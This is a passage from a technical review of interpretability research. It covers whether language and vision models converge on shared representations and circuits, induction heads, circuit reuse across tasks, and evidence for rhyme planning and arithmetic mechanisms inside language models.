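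Even the nearest-neighbour result depends on the size of the test set. Huh and colleagues used only 1,024 captioned photographs, so a car's nearest neighbour might be only vaguely similar to it. With millions of photographs, the nearest neighbour in the image model might be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model might be a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the set to 15 million, and the score for one pair of image and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

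The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the set. The models therefore agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions. This weakens the Aristotelian hypothesis, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, which is not very local. Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, better scores on reasoning benchmarks no longer come with closer agreement with image models, although the trend partly continues on tests closer to next-word prediction.

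*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) instead finds that models' convergence on which inputs are related extends beyond close neighbours, but weakens as tests require closer agreement on distances.

Most of this dispute is about comparing images with text. Models that process the same kind of input agree much more closely. Pairs of such models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on Koepke and colleagues' larger test sets. On detailed captions of photographs from the same category, similarity rankings from six language models correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. This is better evidence for strong universality among language models than the comparisons with image models are. But language models tend to have similar designs, objectives and training text, any of which could explain the resemblance.

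The training objective can matter more than model size for how closely representations match. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that two models trained to predict one representation from another learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their training pairs relate the same underlying states of the world. A text model trained this way, with 109 million parameters, aligned better with vision models than ordinary language models 660 times larger did.

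### The Umwelt hypothesis

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for why networks' representations only partly agree. An animal's *Umwelt* is the world as it perceives it, which depends on its senses and needs. Bees, for example, can see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't. The paper argues that a network's architecture, data and objective give it an Umwelt too, and that networks share representations where these constraints overlap. On this view, a network that recognises dog breeds and one that detects tumours use different image features because each set suits its own task, not because either is a flawed version of an ideal representation.

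Under the Platonic hypothesis, differences between models should shrink as the models become more capable, whereas under the Umwelt hypothesis, some differences should persist and reflect how the models were built. One of Koepke and colleagues' results fits the Umwelt hypothesis better. Giving language models longer captions increased their agreement with image models, but the agreement stopped rising at 100 to 250 words, when it was still well below the agreement between two image models.

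However, much of Bosch and colleagues' evidence comes from animals and human brains, and their hypothesis is compatible with almost any amount of agreement. It is mainly useful here as a warning that if today's language models agree because developers train them in similar ways, a new architecture or objective could make them diverge.

### Sharing a representation but not an algorithm

Even identical representations don't imply the same algorithm. Consider again the driver who can reach the station in nine minutes by the mill or seven by the bridge. Suppose three networks store these times in the same two neurons, as (9, 7), and do the same for every other map. They then use the times differently:

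| How the network chooses | Choice with (9, 7) | Choice if researchers change the 9 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shorter time | Bridge | Mill |
| Takes the longer time, for a scenic drive | Mill | Bridge |
| Always turns east, and uses the times only to estimate arrival | Bridge | Bridge |

The networks would look identical in any comparison of these activations. The first and third both choose the bridge, but the first compares routes by an objective and the third follows a heuristic. Researchers can tell them apart by changing a stored time and checking whether the choice changes. A network like the third is plausible, because the Sokoban network also estimates its future reward without using the estimate to choose a move.

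Image classifiers can have similar representations but use them differently. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) studied classifiers trained to resist small image changes designed to fool them. On the ImageNet dataset, more resistant models had more similar representations just before the final layer, but they agreed less often about what an image showed. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer, and retraining that layer made the predictions more alike. On two smaller datasets, most measures showed no clear link between resistance and similar representations.

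Two networks can also use the same algorithm with different representations. Suppose two networks each use the Clock method with a single frequency to add on a 12-hour clock. The nearest neighbours of 3 on the circle are 2 and 4 with frequency 1, but 8 and 10 with frequency 5. If *k* is 2, the nearest-neighbour score is zero for every number, even though both networks add angles in the same way. Real networks combine several frequencies, so their scores might be higher, but a low score would still not show that the algorithms differ.

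In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues cite the studies by Gröger's and Koepke's teams in concluding that strong universality has less support than weak universality. The close agreement among language models suggests that strong universality may hold better within one type of model than across types, but it doesn't show that those models use their representations the same way. Barez and colleagues warn that if only weak universality holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to others.

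## Comparing circuits across language models and tasks

Researchers also compare circuits, because two models can have similar activations without using the same algorithm. They trace a circuit in one model, then check whether another model has the same parts with the same connections. The induction circuit is the best candidate for a universal circuit in language models.

### Induction heads

The induction circuit pairs a previous-token head with an induction head in a higher layer. Suppose a text contains the tokens "Mrs Dalloway said" and, later, another "Mrs". The previous-token head records at "Dalloway" that the previous token was "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head uses this record to attend to "Dalloway" and raises its probability as the next token.

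A standard transformer needs at least two layers for this, because the previous-token head must run before the induction head can use its output. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's score. The team studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed abruptly in every model with more than one layer, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

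In-context learning improved sharply over the same period. The team measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of prediction error, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. The final difference was roughly the same for models of very different sizes.

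To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, the team changed the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token without help from another layer. In-context learning then developed even in one-layer models, and earlier in deeper ones. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all their in-context learning. For the largest models, the team had no ablations and only 15 checkpoints each, so the evidence is correlational. Other circuits that combine heads from different layers could have formed at the same time and contributed to the improvement.

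Induction heads are defined only by their behaviour, so finding them in many models doesn't show that they all work the same way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2. At the later "Mrs", one head attends to the earlier "Mrs" and copies its position. The induction head then attends to the position after that, which holds "Dalloway". Both circuits continue a repeated sequence, but only the usual one stores a record of the previous token. Induction heads are therefore better evidence for weak universality than for strong universality.

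The circuit also becomes more complex in larger models, although Barez and colleagues report that its core principle stays the same. Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model match by meaning as well as by exact token. One attended from a German sentence to the corresponding words in its English and French versions. Another, given lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type.

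Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, offer a partial explanation of why training finds this circuit so reliably. They studied a simplified transformer on a minimal copying task and proved that training can only move its weights within a 19-dimensional subspace. They found that three of those dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head. The time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples that time.

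An induction head compares many positions and attends to the one that best matches the current token. This resembles search, but nothing in the circuit evaluates how good the resulting prediction would be. Olsson and colleagues give an example from the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and then by "Potter". Once induction heads had formed, models became worse at predicting "Potter", because the heads promoted "Dursley". Unlike the regression networks that learned gradient descent, the induction circuit does not compute errors on its examples and reduce them. The best example of a recurring mechanism in language models is therefore copying, not optimisation.

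### Training runs and model sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, across 300 billion tokens of training. The four simple tasks were completing a range of years with a later year, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun to match a name, and indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, a model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom were at the station, and Tom gave a map to" with "Anna".

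For each checkpoint, an automatic method estimated how much every connection mattered. The team kept the smallest set of top-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They examined the IOI circuit most closely, because Kevin Wang and colleagues had already described one in GPT-2 Small in 2022. In Pythia, it works as follows:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "Tom" has appeared twice.
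2. Inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from "Tom".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Anna", and copy it to the output. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of "Tom".

Individual heads did not keep these roles throughout training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one after 30 billion. The main successor head, which promotes the next item in a series such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost its function late in training just as another head took it over. The model's performance remained stable.

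The algorithm was stable too. The team measured how much of the effect at each step came from the expected heads. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. The scores did not change dramatically when heads swapped roles. However, the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, and larger models generally used more components. Copy-suppression heads improved performance in Pythia but had reduced it in GPT-2 Small.

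This is good evidence for weak universality across sizes, but Tigges and colleagues checked the algorithm's stability only for IOI. The models also share an architecture and a training dataset, which makes agreement more likely. The team warns that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

Trott's comparison of Pythia seeds, described earlier, shows how much varies when only the random start and data order change. Previous-token heads appeared around the time Tigges and colleagues saw induction heads, which depend on them. The curves showing how strongly the heads attended to the previous token had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds at the same model size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and the heads became more selective. But in the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, the heads ended up in layer 3 for some seeds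 and layer 4 for others. Trott measured only where the heads attended, so the study doesn't show that they play the same part in each model's predictions.

Networks trained from different seeds can differ in more than position. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained transformers with 26 million parameters on artificial documents in which an item's first value appears several times and its new value then appears once. The network must give the latest value. This is also always the rarest value, so a network can get the same training score by choosing either the latest value or the rarest.

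To see how the networks responded to repetition, Liao and Liang edited test documents so that the old value appeared once and the latest value several times. A network that relies on rarity should shift towards the old value. They trained networks from three seeds in each of 25 settings, and all 75 networks had at least 99.9% accuracy on unedited documents. But in 13 settings, the share of edited documents that produced this shift differed by more than 30 percentage points between seeds. In the most extreme case, the share was 10% for one seed and 98% for another.

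The timing was much more consistent. The circuit for retrieving values formed before step 1,000 when documents repeated the old value 16 times, and near step 6,000 when they repeated it three times. Liao and Liang conclude that the training data determined when a mechanism appeared but not which one. They inferred differences in mechanism from the networks' outputs, so some of these networks may share most of their circuitry. Still, their result suggests that separate runs should learn the same rule if the training data favour it over the alternatives, but may not if several rules fit the data equally well.

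### Transformers and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared the 160-million-parameter Pythia model with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. Mamba has no attention heads. Instead, it keeps a fixed-size state that it updates at every token as it reads, and it has a short convolution that mixes each token with the few before it. The two models shared a training dataset and a tokenizer.

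The team trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most closely over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74. As a control, they trained two sets of autoencoders on the same Pythia model, and the correlation between their matched features averaged only 0.81. For two Pythia models with different seeds it averaged 0.76, so changing the architecture as well made little further difference.

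The matching features also appeared at corresponding depths. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, and a feature in Pythia usually matched one at about twice its layer number in Mamba. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, so the average correlation is less informative about the features that would matter most for a sophisticated algorithm.

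Wang and colleagues then looked for an induction circuit in Mamba by replacing parts of its computation with those from a run on an altered text. The running state in layer 17 mattered most. In the "Mrs Dalloway said" example, the convolution combines "Mrs" with "Dalloway", and the model writes the pair into its running state. When "Mrs" appears again, the model uses the state to retrieve "Dalloway".

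Mamba writes the pair one token late, at "said", although it already has all the information it needs at "Dalloway". Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif. They saw the same delay in an early investigation of IOI and don't know what causes it. In a transformer, the pair stays at "Dalloway", where the induction head reads it.

They conclude that both models use the same induction algorithm, which links each token to the one before it, stores the link and looks it up later. This description is abstract, but it excludes some mechanisms, such as GPT-2's alternative, which finds the earlier "Mrs" and moves forward by one position. The comparison is qualitative, however, and covers one small model of each type. It shows that induction doesn't require attention, but is only weak evidence about whether more complicated circuits would also be preserved across architectures.

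### Model families

Models from different developers usually differ in several ways at once, including architecture, training data and how they divide text into tokens. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) compared models from several families, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, on a task that requires comparing numbers. The models in Alibaba's Qwen family had very similar circuits, in which a few attention heads write the relevant information into the residual stream. In the other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread across many components.

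Bhardia and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour is not evidence of a universal mechanism. That seems right, though the result does not explain the difference. Qwen models share much of their design and training, so their agreement may reflect one developer's methods more than the task. A concentrated circuit and a distributed one could also carry out the same steps. To test this, researchers would need to work out what each circuit computes, not only where the information appears.

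Some smaller components do recur across model families. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work that found successor heads in several families. It also cites a study of Google's Gemma 2B that found consistent circuits for subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish. A single head with a simple function may therefore be more universal than the circuits that use it.

### Programming languages

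*What, Where, and How* compares Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs, such as loops and imports. For each construct, the study recorded which neurons were strongly active in all 50 prompts that contained it. It then removed the neurons that were also active when the keyword appeared outside its normal role, for example in a comment, which left neurons specific to the construct rather than to the word.

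Dedicated neurons went largely to the same constructs in both models. When the study ranked constructs by the share of their neurons that were specific to them, the correlation between the models' rankings was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. In both models, this share was two to three times as large for Rust constructs as for Python ones, which the study attributes to Rust's stricter syntax.

The two models differed much more in where and how the processing happened. The share of specific neurons peaked around layers 17 to 19 of Qwen's 28 layers, but at layers 6 and 7 of DeepSeek's 32. For six Python constructs, including `import` and `break`, Qwen had a burst of active neurons at layers 2 and 3. DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12, after which the number rose smoothly. Both models reused neurons for equivalent constructs in the two languages, but DeepSeek did so almost twice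 as much.

These "circuits" are sets of neurons without the connections between them. Agreement about which constructs have dedicated neurons is therefore evidence of shared content, but not that the models process it with the same algorithm. The study tested causal effects only in Qwen on Python, and reports results for seven constructs. Removing the neurons specific to each construct had the predicted effect clearly for four and marginally for two, while `break` failed the test.

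Probes distinguished constructs from keywords with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer of Qwen, so the information is available long before the peak at layer 17. The peak shows only where the most strongly active neurons are most specific. The difference in depth still matters in practice, because an intervention designed for layer 6 of DeepSeek would probably target the wrong layer in Qwen.

### Reusing a circuit for another task

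If a model handled every task with a separate circuit, researchers would have to analyse each one from scratch. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for components that GPT-2 Medium reuses. They first found the IOI circuit, which differed slightly from the one in GPT-2 Small, and then traced the circuit for a task called Colored Objects. A typical prompt lists a green cup, a red pen and a blue hat, and ends with a question about the colour of the pen.

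The tasks look different, but in both the model has to find a repeated word and use it to choose which earlier word to copy. The repetition of "Tom" in IOI marks the name to avoid, while the repetition of "pen" in Colored Objects points to the colour to choose. Many of the same heads detect the repetition and copy the answer in both tasks. Of the 32 most important heads, the two circuits shared 25 (78%). The main difference was that Colored Objects used three "content gatherer" heads, which collect information about the question, whereas IOI used three inhibition heads and a head that lowers the score of the wrong name.

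GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always chose one of the three listed colours. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, including the correct one. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads, and the score-lowering head, to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

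The researchers had to know the right answer to identify the wrong colours, so this was not a practical way to improve the model. Redirecting only the score-lowering head raised accuracy to 78.1%, which is unsurprising because that head reduces the score of whatever it attends to. The inhibition heads provide stronger evidence. Redirecting them alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the heads that copy the answer then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as Merullo and colleagues had predicted from the IOI circuit, which came from a different task.

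Counting shared components is a less reliable way to detect a shared algorithm. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that circuits for different tasks can share many components but few connections. The overlap in connections was often only 0.05 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 (none shared) to 1 (identical circuits). Circuits for two tasks can therefore include the same head but connect it to different parts of the model.

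*Circuit Compositions* (2024) studied circuits for editing strings of text. Most pairs of circuits had a component overlap of 0.20 to 0.30, while those for reversing, swapping and shifting had 0.36 to 0.42, which makes sense because these operations are similar. Despite this higher overlap, these three circuits worked less well on one another's tasks than other circuits did.

### Circuits that overlap even for unrelated tasks

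*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested whether a circuit is specific to its task. The study used two Gemma 2 models with 2 billion parameters, two Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion, and Qwen3 with 4 billion. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and once with individual MLP neurons. They estimated importance with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

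A useful circuit should be *consistent*, meaning that most of an example's important components also belong to the task's circuit. It should also be *specific*, so that ablating a task's own circuit does more damage than ablating another task's. Neither type of circuit had both properties:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's components that are in the task's circuit (median; EAP-IG / RelP) | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
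| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another's (EAP-IG / RelP) | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

Ablating the addition circuit made of whole components could harm performance on the science questions about as much as ablating the circuit for those questions. In early tests on Gemma, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, a possible compromise between components and neurons, were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

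These results may mean that the shared components are general-purpose machinery. A model doesn't need a separate way of copying a word for every task. Li and Subramani found that all six circuits in one of the Llama models shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. Two of the heads attended to relevant words in every task. The third sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern called an attention sink. Ablating the components that two tasks shared also usually did more damage than ablating those that only one of them used.

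The other reading is that these circuits are too coarse to explain any particular task. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and two tasks could use entirely different neurons in the same block. Both circuits would then include the block even if the tasks shared no computation. The neuron circuits are much more specific, which supports this reading.

Some of the overlap is also unavoidable because the circuits consist mostly of MLP blocks, and each model has few of them. The Gemma models have 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% for an example is about 23 components. With EAP-IG, more than 90% of the components in the Gemma circuits were MLP blocks. If two circuits each contain 21 of the 26 blocks, they must share at least 16, however different the tasks are. The overlap also depends on the method used to find the circuits. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the *same*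 task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for *different* tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

A component that every task needs is both general-purpose and uninformative about any one task. For most of the shared MLP blocks, it is safer to say only that they are uninformative about any one task, because nobody has shown what they contribute. Addition was an exception to the general pattern. Removing the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

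Li and Subramani point out that earlier studies of reuse, including Merullo and colleagues', did not test whether the shared components were needed for every task. The criticism is fair, but it applies less to the IOI and Colored Objects circuits than to results based only on overlap figures. Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, identified what the shared heads do, and correctly predicted the effect of changing them. They also note that the circuit for completing a range of years in GPT-2 Small shares essentially no heads with that model's IOI circuit, so the shared heads don't seem to be needed for every task.

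The same problem would affect a search for a general-purpose optimiser. If a model used one search procedure for many tasks, its components would appear in many circuits. A specificity test would then make them look like general background components. Overlap could help researchers decide where to look, but they would still need to show that the shared components generate or compare candidates, and that changing a candidate's score changes the choice in several tasks. None of these studies tested this. The shared attention heads whose roles they identified detect repetition, direct attention or copy words.

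## Planning, search and arithmetic inside language models

The circuits known to recur across language models mostly copy words or direct attention. Language models might also contain something closer to optimisation, which researchers could miss by studying simple tasks and tracing whole heads and layers. Several teams have looked for it by trying to follow specific ideas through a model, such as a word it hasn't written yet.

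### Attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced the model's MLPs with a transcoder that had 30 million features across all layers. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using only a few features at a time. The researchers could then calculate how strongly each feature influenced the others in this "replacement model".

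An attribution graph shows these influences for a single prompt as arrows between nodes. Some nodes are features, and others stand for the replacement model's errors, which nobody can interpret. The team removes the weakest nodes and groups similar features by hand.

For example, Claude correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the team suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model therefore combined two facts, although the graph also showed a shortcut alongside the two steps. This is more than copying, but the task didn't require comparing alternatives.

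The method takes attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attends where it does. The graphs gave the team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and even they capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues present these cases as proof that a mechanism operates on certain prompts, but say they can't guarantee that it operates on others.

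### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best evidence of planning comes from a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, before Claude began the second line. They had expected Claude to improvise, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

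When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and also changed the words leading up to it, producing a line about "a powerful habit". The graph for the word "like" suggests that the "rabbit" features affect these earlier words by promoting features for comparisons, which lead to "like a starving rabbit". Inserting a feature for "green", taken from another poem, affected the final word only when the team inserted it at the newline. When they inserted planned words in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

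This is look-ahead, because the model represents a later word and uses it to choose earlier ones. It may not be the model's usual method, since the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder missed such features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan.

### Represented but not used

Later studies tested whether open models do the same. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest model of each family, a probe on the newline did clearly better than one on the first word of the second line, so information about the rhyme was concentrated at the newline.

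They then used activation patching to see whether the models relied on it. Suppose the first line ends in "fright". They replaced the activations at one position with those from a version that ends in "fear", and checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear". They used five pairs of prompts and generated 20 lines for each pair. The results for four of the larger models, with activations replaced in every layer, were:

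| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. In the other 13 models, patching the newline produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. Those models seem to take the rhyme from the end of the first line when they generate the rhyming word, even if a probe can also find it at the newline. Probing alone would have suggested planning in models that don't rely on the information at the newline.

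In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information from the last word of a line to the newline. Patching only that route produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing everything at the newline in the best single layer. This shows that the model uses the information at the newline, but not that it has chosen a rhyming word by then, because the heads might only copy the sound that the next line has to match.

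In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for Claude's mechanism in four smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, inserting a feature for a rhyming word at the newline made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but didn't change the rhyme at the end as expected. The features might have been the wrong ones, because Jacopin selected them by the words they promote, which favours features that act on the next token.

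To rule this out, Jacopin also replaced the entire state of the newline in Gemma 2 2B, at every layer, with the state from a poem that differed only in the last word of the third line. The fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jacopin concludes that the experiments failed to recover Claude's mechanism at this scale, and does not claim that they refute it.

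### Whether the plan shapes the line

A model that plans a rhyme should also choose the earlier words in the line so that they lead up to it. A model that only stores the sound it needs could write those words without using that information. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested for planning in *What's the Plan?* on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines that ended in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at the end of a new first line.

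For example, after a line ending in "brick", Gemma 2 9B continued with "enduring every trick". When steered towards words like "pain", it wrote "enduring sun and rain" instead. Most models produced the new rhyme under steering about as often as they normally rhymed. To test whether the words before the rhyme helped produce it, the team deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had each model finish the remaining fragment. All the models supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, and most did about as well on steered lines as on normal ones.

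Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal. Their results support this if planning means that information about the ending influences the words before it. But steering usually worked only at the last word of the first line, and had a strong effect at the newline only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The fragments may also contain clues that have little to do with planning a rhyme. For instance, a poem about the night is likely to mention light, which happens to rhyme with it.

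In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) reached a more negative conclusion about couplets. They used transcoders to find features for rhyming sounds in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When they changed these features at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-parameter model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, though it normally rhymed only 60% of the time. The words in the middle of the second line changed too. However, with the steering still on, the model found the new rhyme about equally often whether it was finishing the new line or the original one, so the new words didn't seem to prepare for the new rhyme.

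Both studies include Qwen3 models, but they use different tests. Maar and colleagues compared a line's own rhyme with other rhymes after removing the first line, while Hanna and Ameisen compared two possible lead-ups to the same rhyme. A weak tendency to prepare for the rhyme could therefore show up in the first test but not the second.

Hanna and Ameisen found clearer evidence of planning over a shorter distance. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually did, while the two smallest always wrote "a". In the models that succeeded, features for "accountant" were active before the article, and removing them made "an" less likely. Boosting the same kind of feature corrected many errors in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests they had a weaker version of the mechanism.

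Language models also sometimes plan ahead when writing code. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) counted a feature as planning only if it encoded a later token and suppressing it changed the next token, changed something in between, and removed the later token. In one task, Gemma-2-2B had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the team suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

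The same model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" for the carrot couplet, but nothing met the criteria for planning. Features for "habit" mattered only at the final word. On coding tasks, the model switched between planning and improvisation, sometimes from one token to the next.

Even the successful cases don't suggest one shared planner. Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets but contributed little when the model answered questions. Hanna and Ameisen likewise describe planning in Qwen-3 as a set of piecemeal abilities, and they expect a model to learn whichever ones reduce its training loss most.

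### Two candidates without a visible comparison

The carrot couplet is the closest of these cases to search, because the model represents two possible endings at once. But the experiments don't show how it chooses between them. It might evaluate how well a line could lead up to each word, or it might pick "rabbit" simply because "carrot" activates it more strongly than the other candidate. Lindsey and colleagues showed that when they removed one candidate, the model ended the line with the other, which would happen under either explanation.

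A better test would leave both candidate words in place, change only a feature that measures how well one of them fits, and check whether the model switches to the other and changes the words leading up to it to match. The studies of open models tested whether a model represents or uses a particular word or rhyme, but not whether it compares two possible words. The evidence therefore supports look-ahead in some language models, but not yet search within a single pass.

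### Three accounts of addition

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J-6B and two Llama 3 models. They found what they call a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm, even though addition has simple methods that always work. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late MLP layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic.

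Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as the first number being even. On "226 − 68 =", many such neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the top answer. The team could classify 91% of the important neurons in this way, although they defined the categories after looking at the neurons.

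They then removed all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on problems to which the heuristic applied fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, generally more than on other problems. Removing neurons from several relevant heuristics at once lowered accuracy much more. When the model made errors, it had enough relevant neurons, but they seemed to give the correct answer too little support.

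Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe something more orderly in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number *a* by its position along a line and on several circles:

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with a circle makes a helix. When they replaced GPT-J's activations for a number with a helical approximation, the approximation had 86% of the effect of inserting the real activations. In their account, attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. They identify this process with the Clock algorithm from modular addition.

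The third account comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95. The model also uses its "6 plus 9" features outside explicit sums. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes began in 1960, they help the model predict the year 1995. When the team replaced them with features for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

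### How the accounts could fit together

The helix describes how a model stores numbers, while the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with them, so these accounts cover different parts of the computation. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that wave-based representations are one part of a larger mechanism. A neuron that responds to even numbers could take its input from the circle with period 2, and one that responds to a range of answers could take its input from the line or the largest circle.

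The same idea could explain Claude's two pathways. On the circle with period 100, 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. Their sum, 342°, is the position of 95, but 94 and 96 are only 3.6° away, so a slightly inaccurate reading gives a rough answer. On the circle with period 10, the angles are 216° and 324°. Their sum, 540°, is the same position as 180°, which represents a last digit of 5. Neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so this circle gives the last digit much more reliably. Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't test Claude, so this link between the accounts is only a possibility.

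Researchers still disagree about how the models get from two numbers to their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark treat the helix that represents the sum as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm. But the helix is the MLPs' output, and it doesn't show how they compute it. Neurons that each recognise certain pairs of numbers could together produce the same helix without adding angles in any uniform way. To distinguish the two possibilities, researchers would have to show either that the same operation works across all pairs or that different pairs depend on different neurons.

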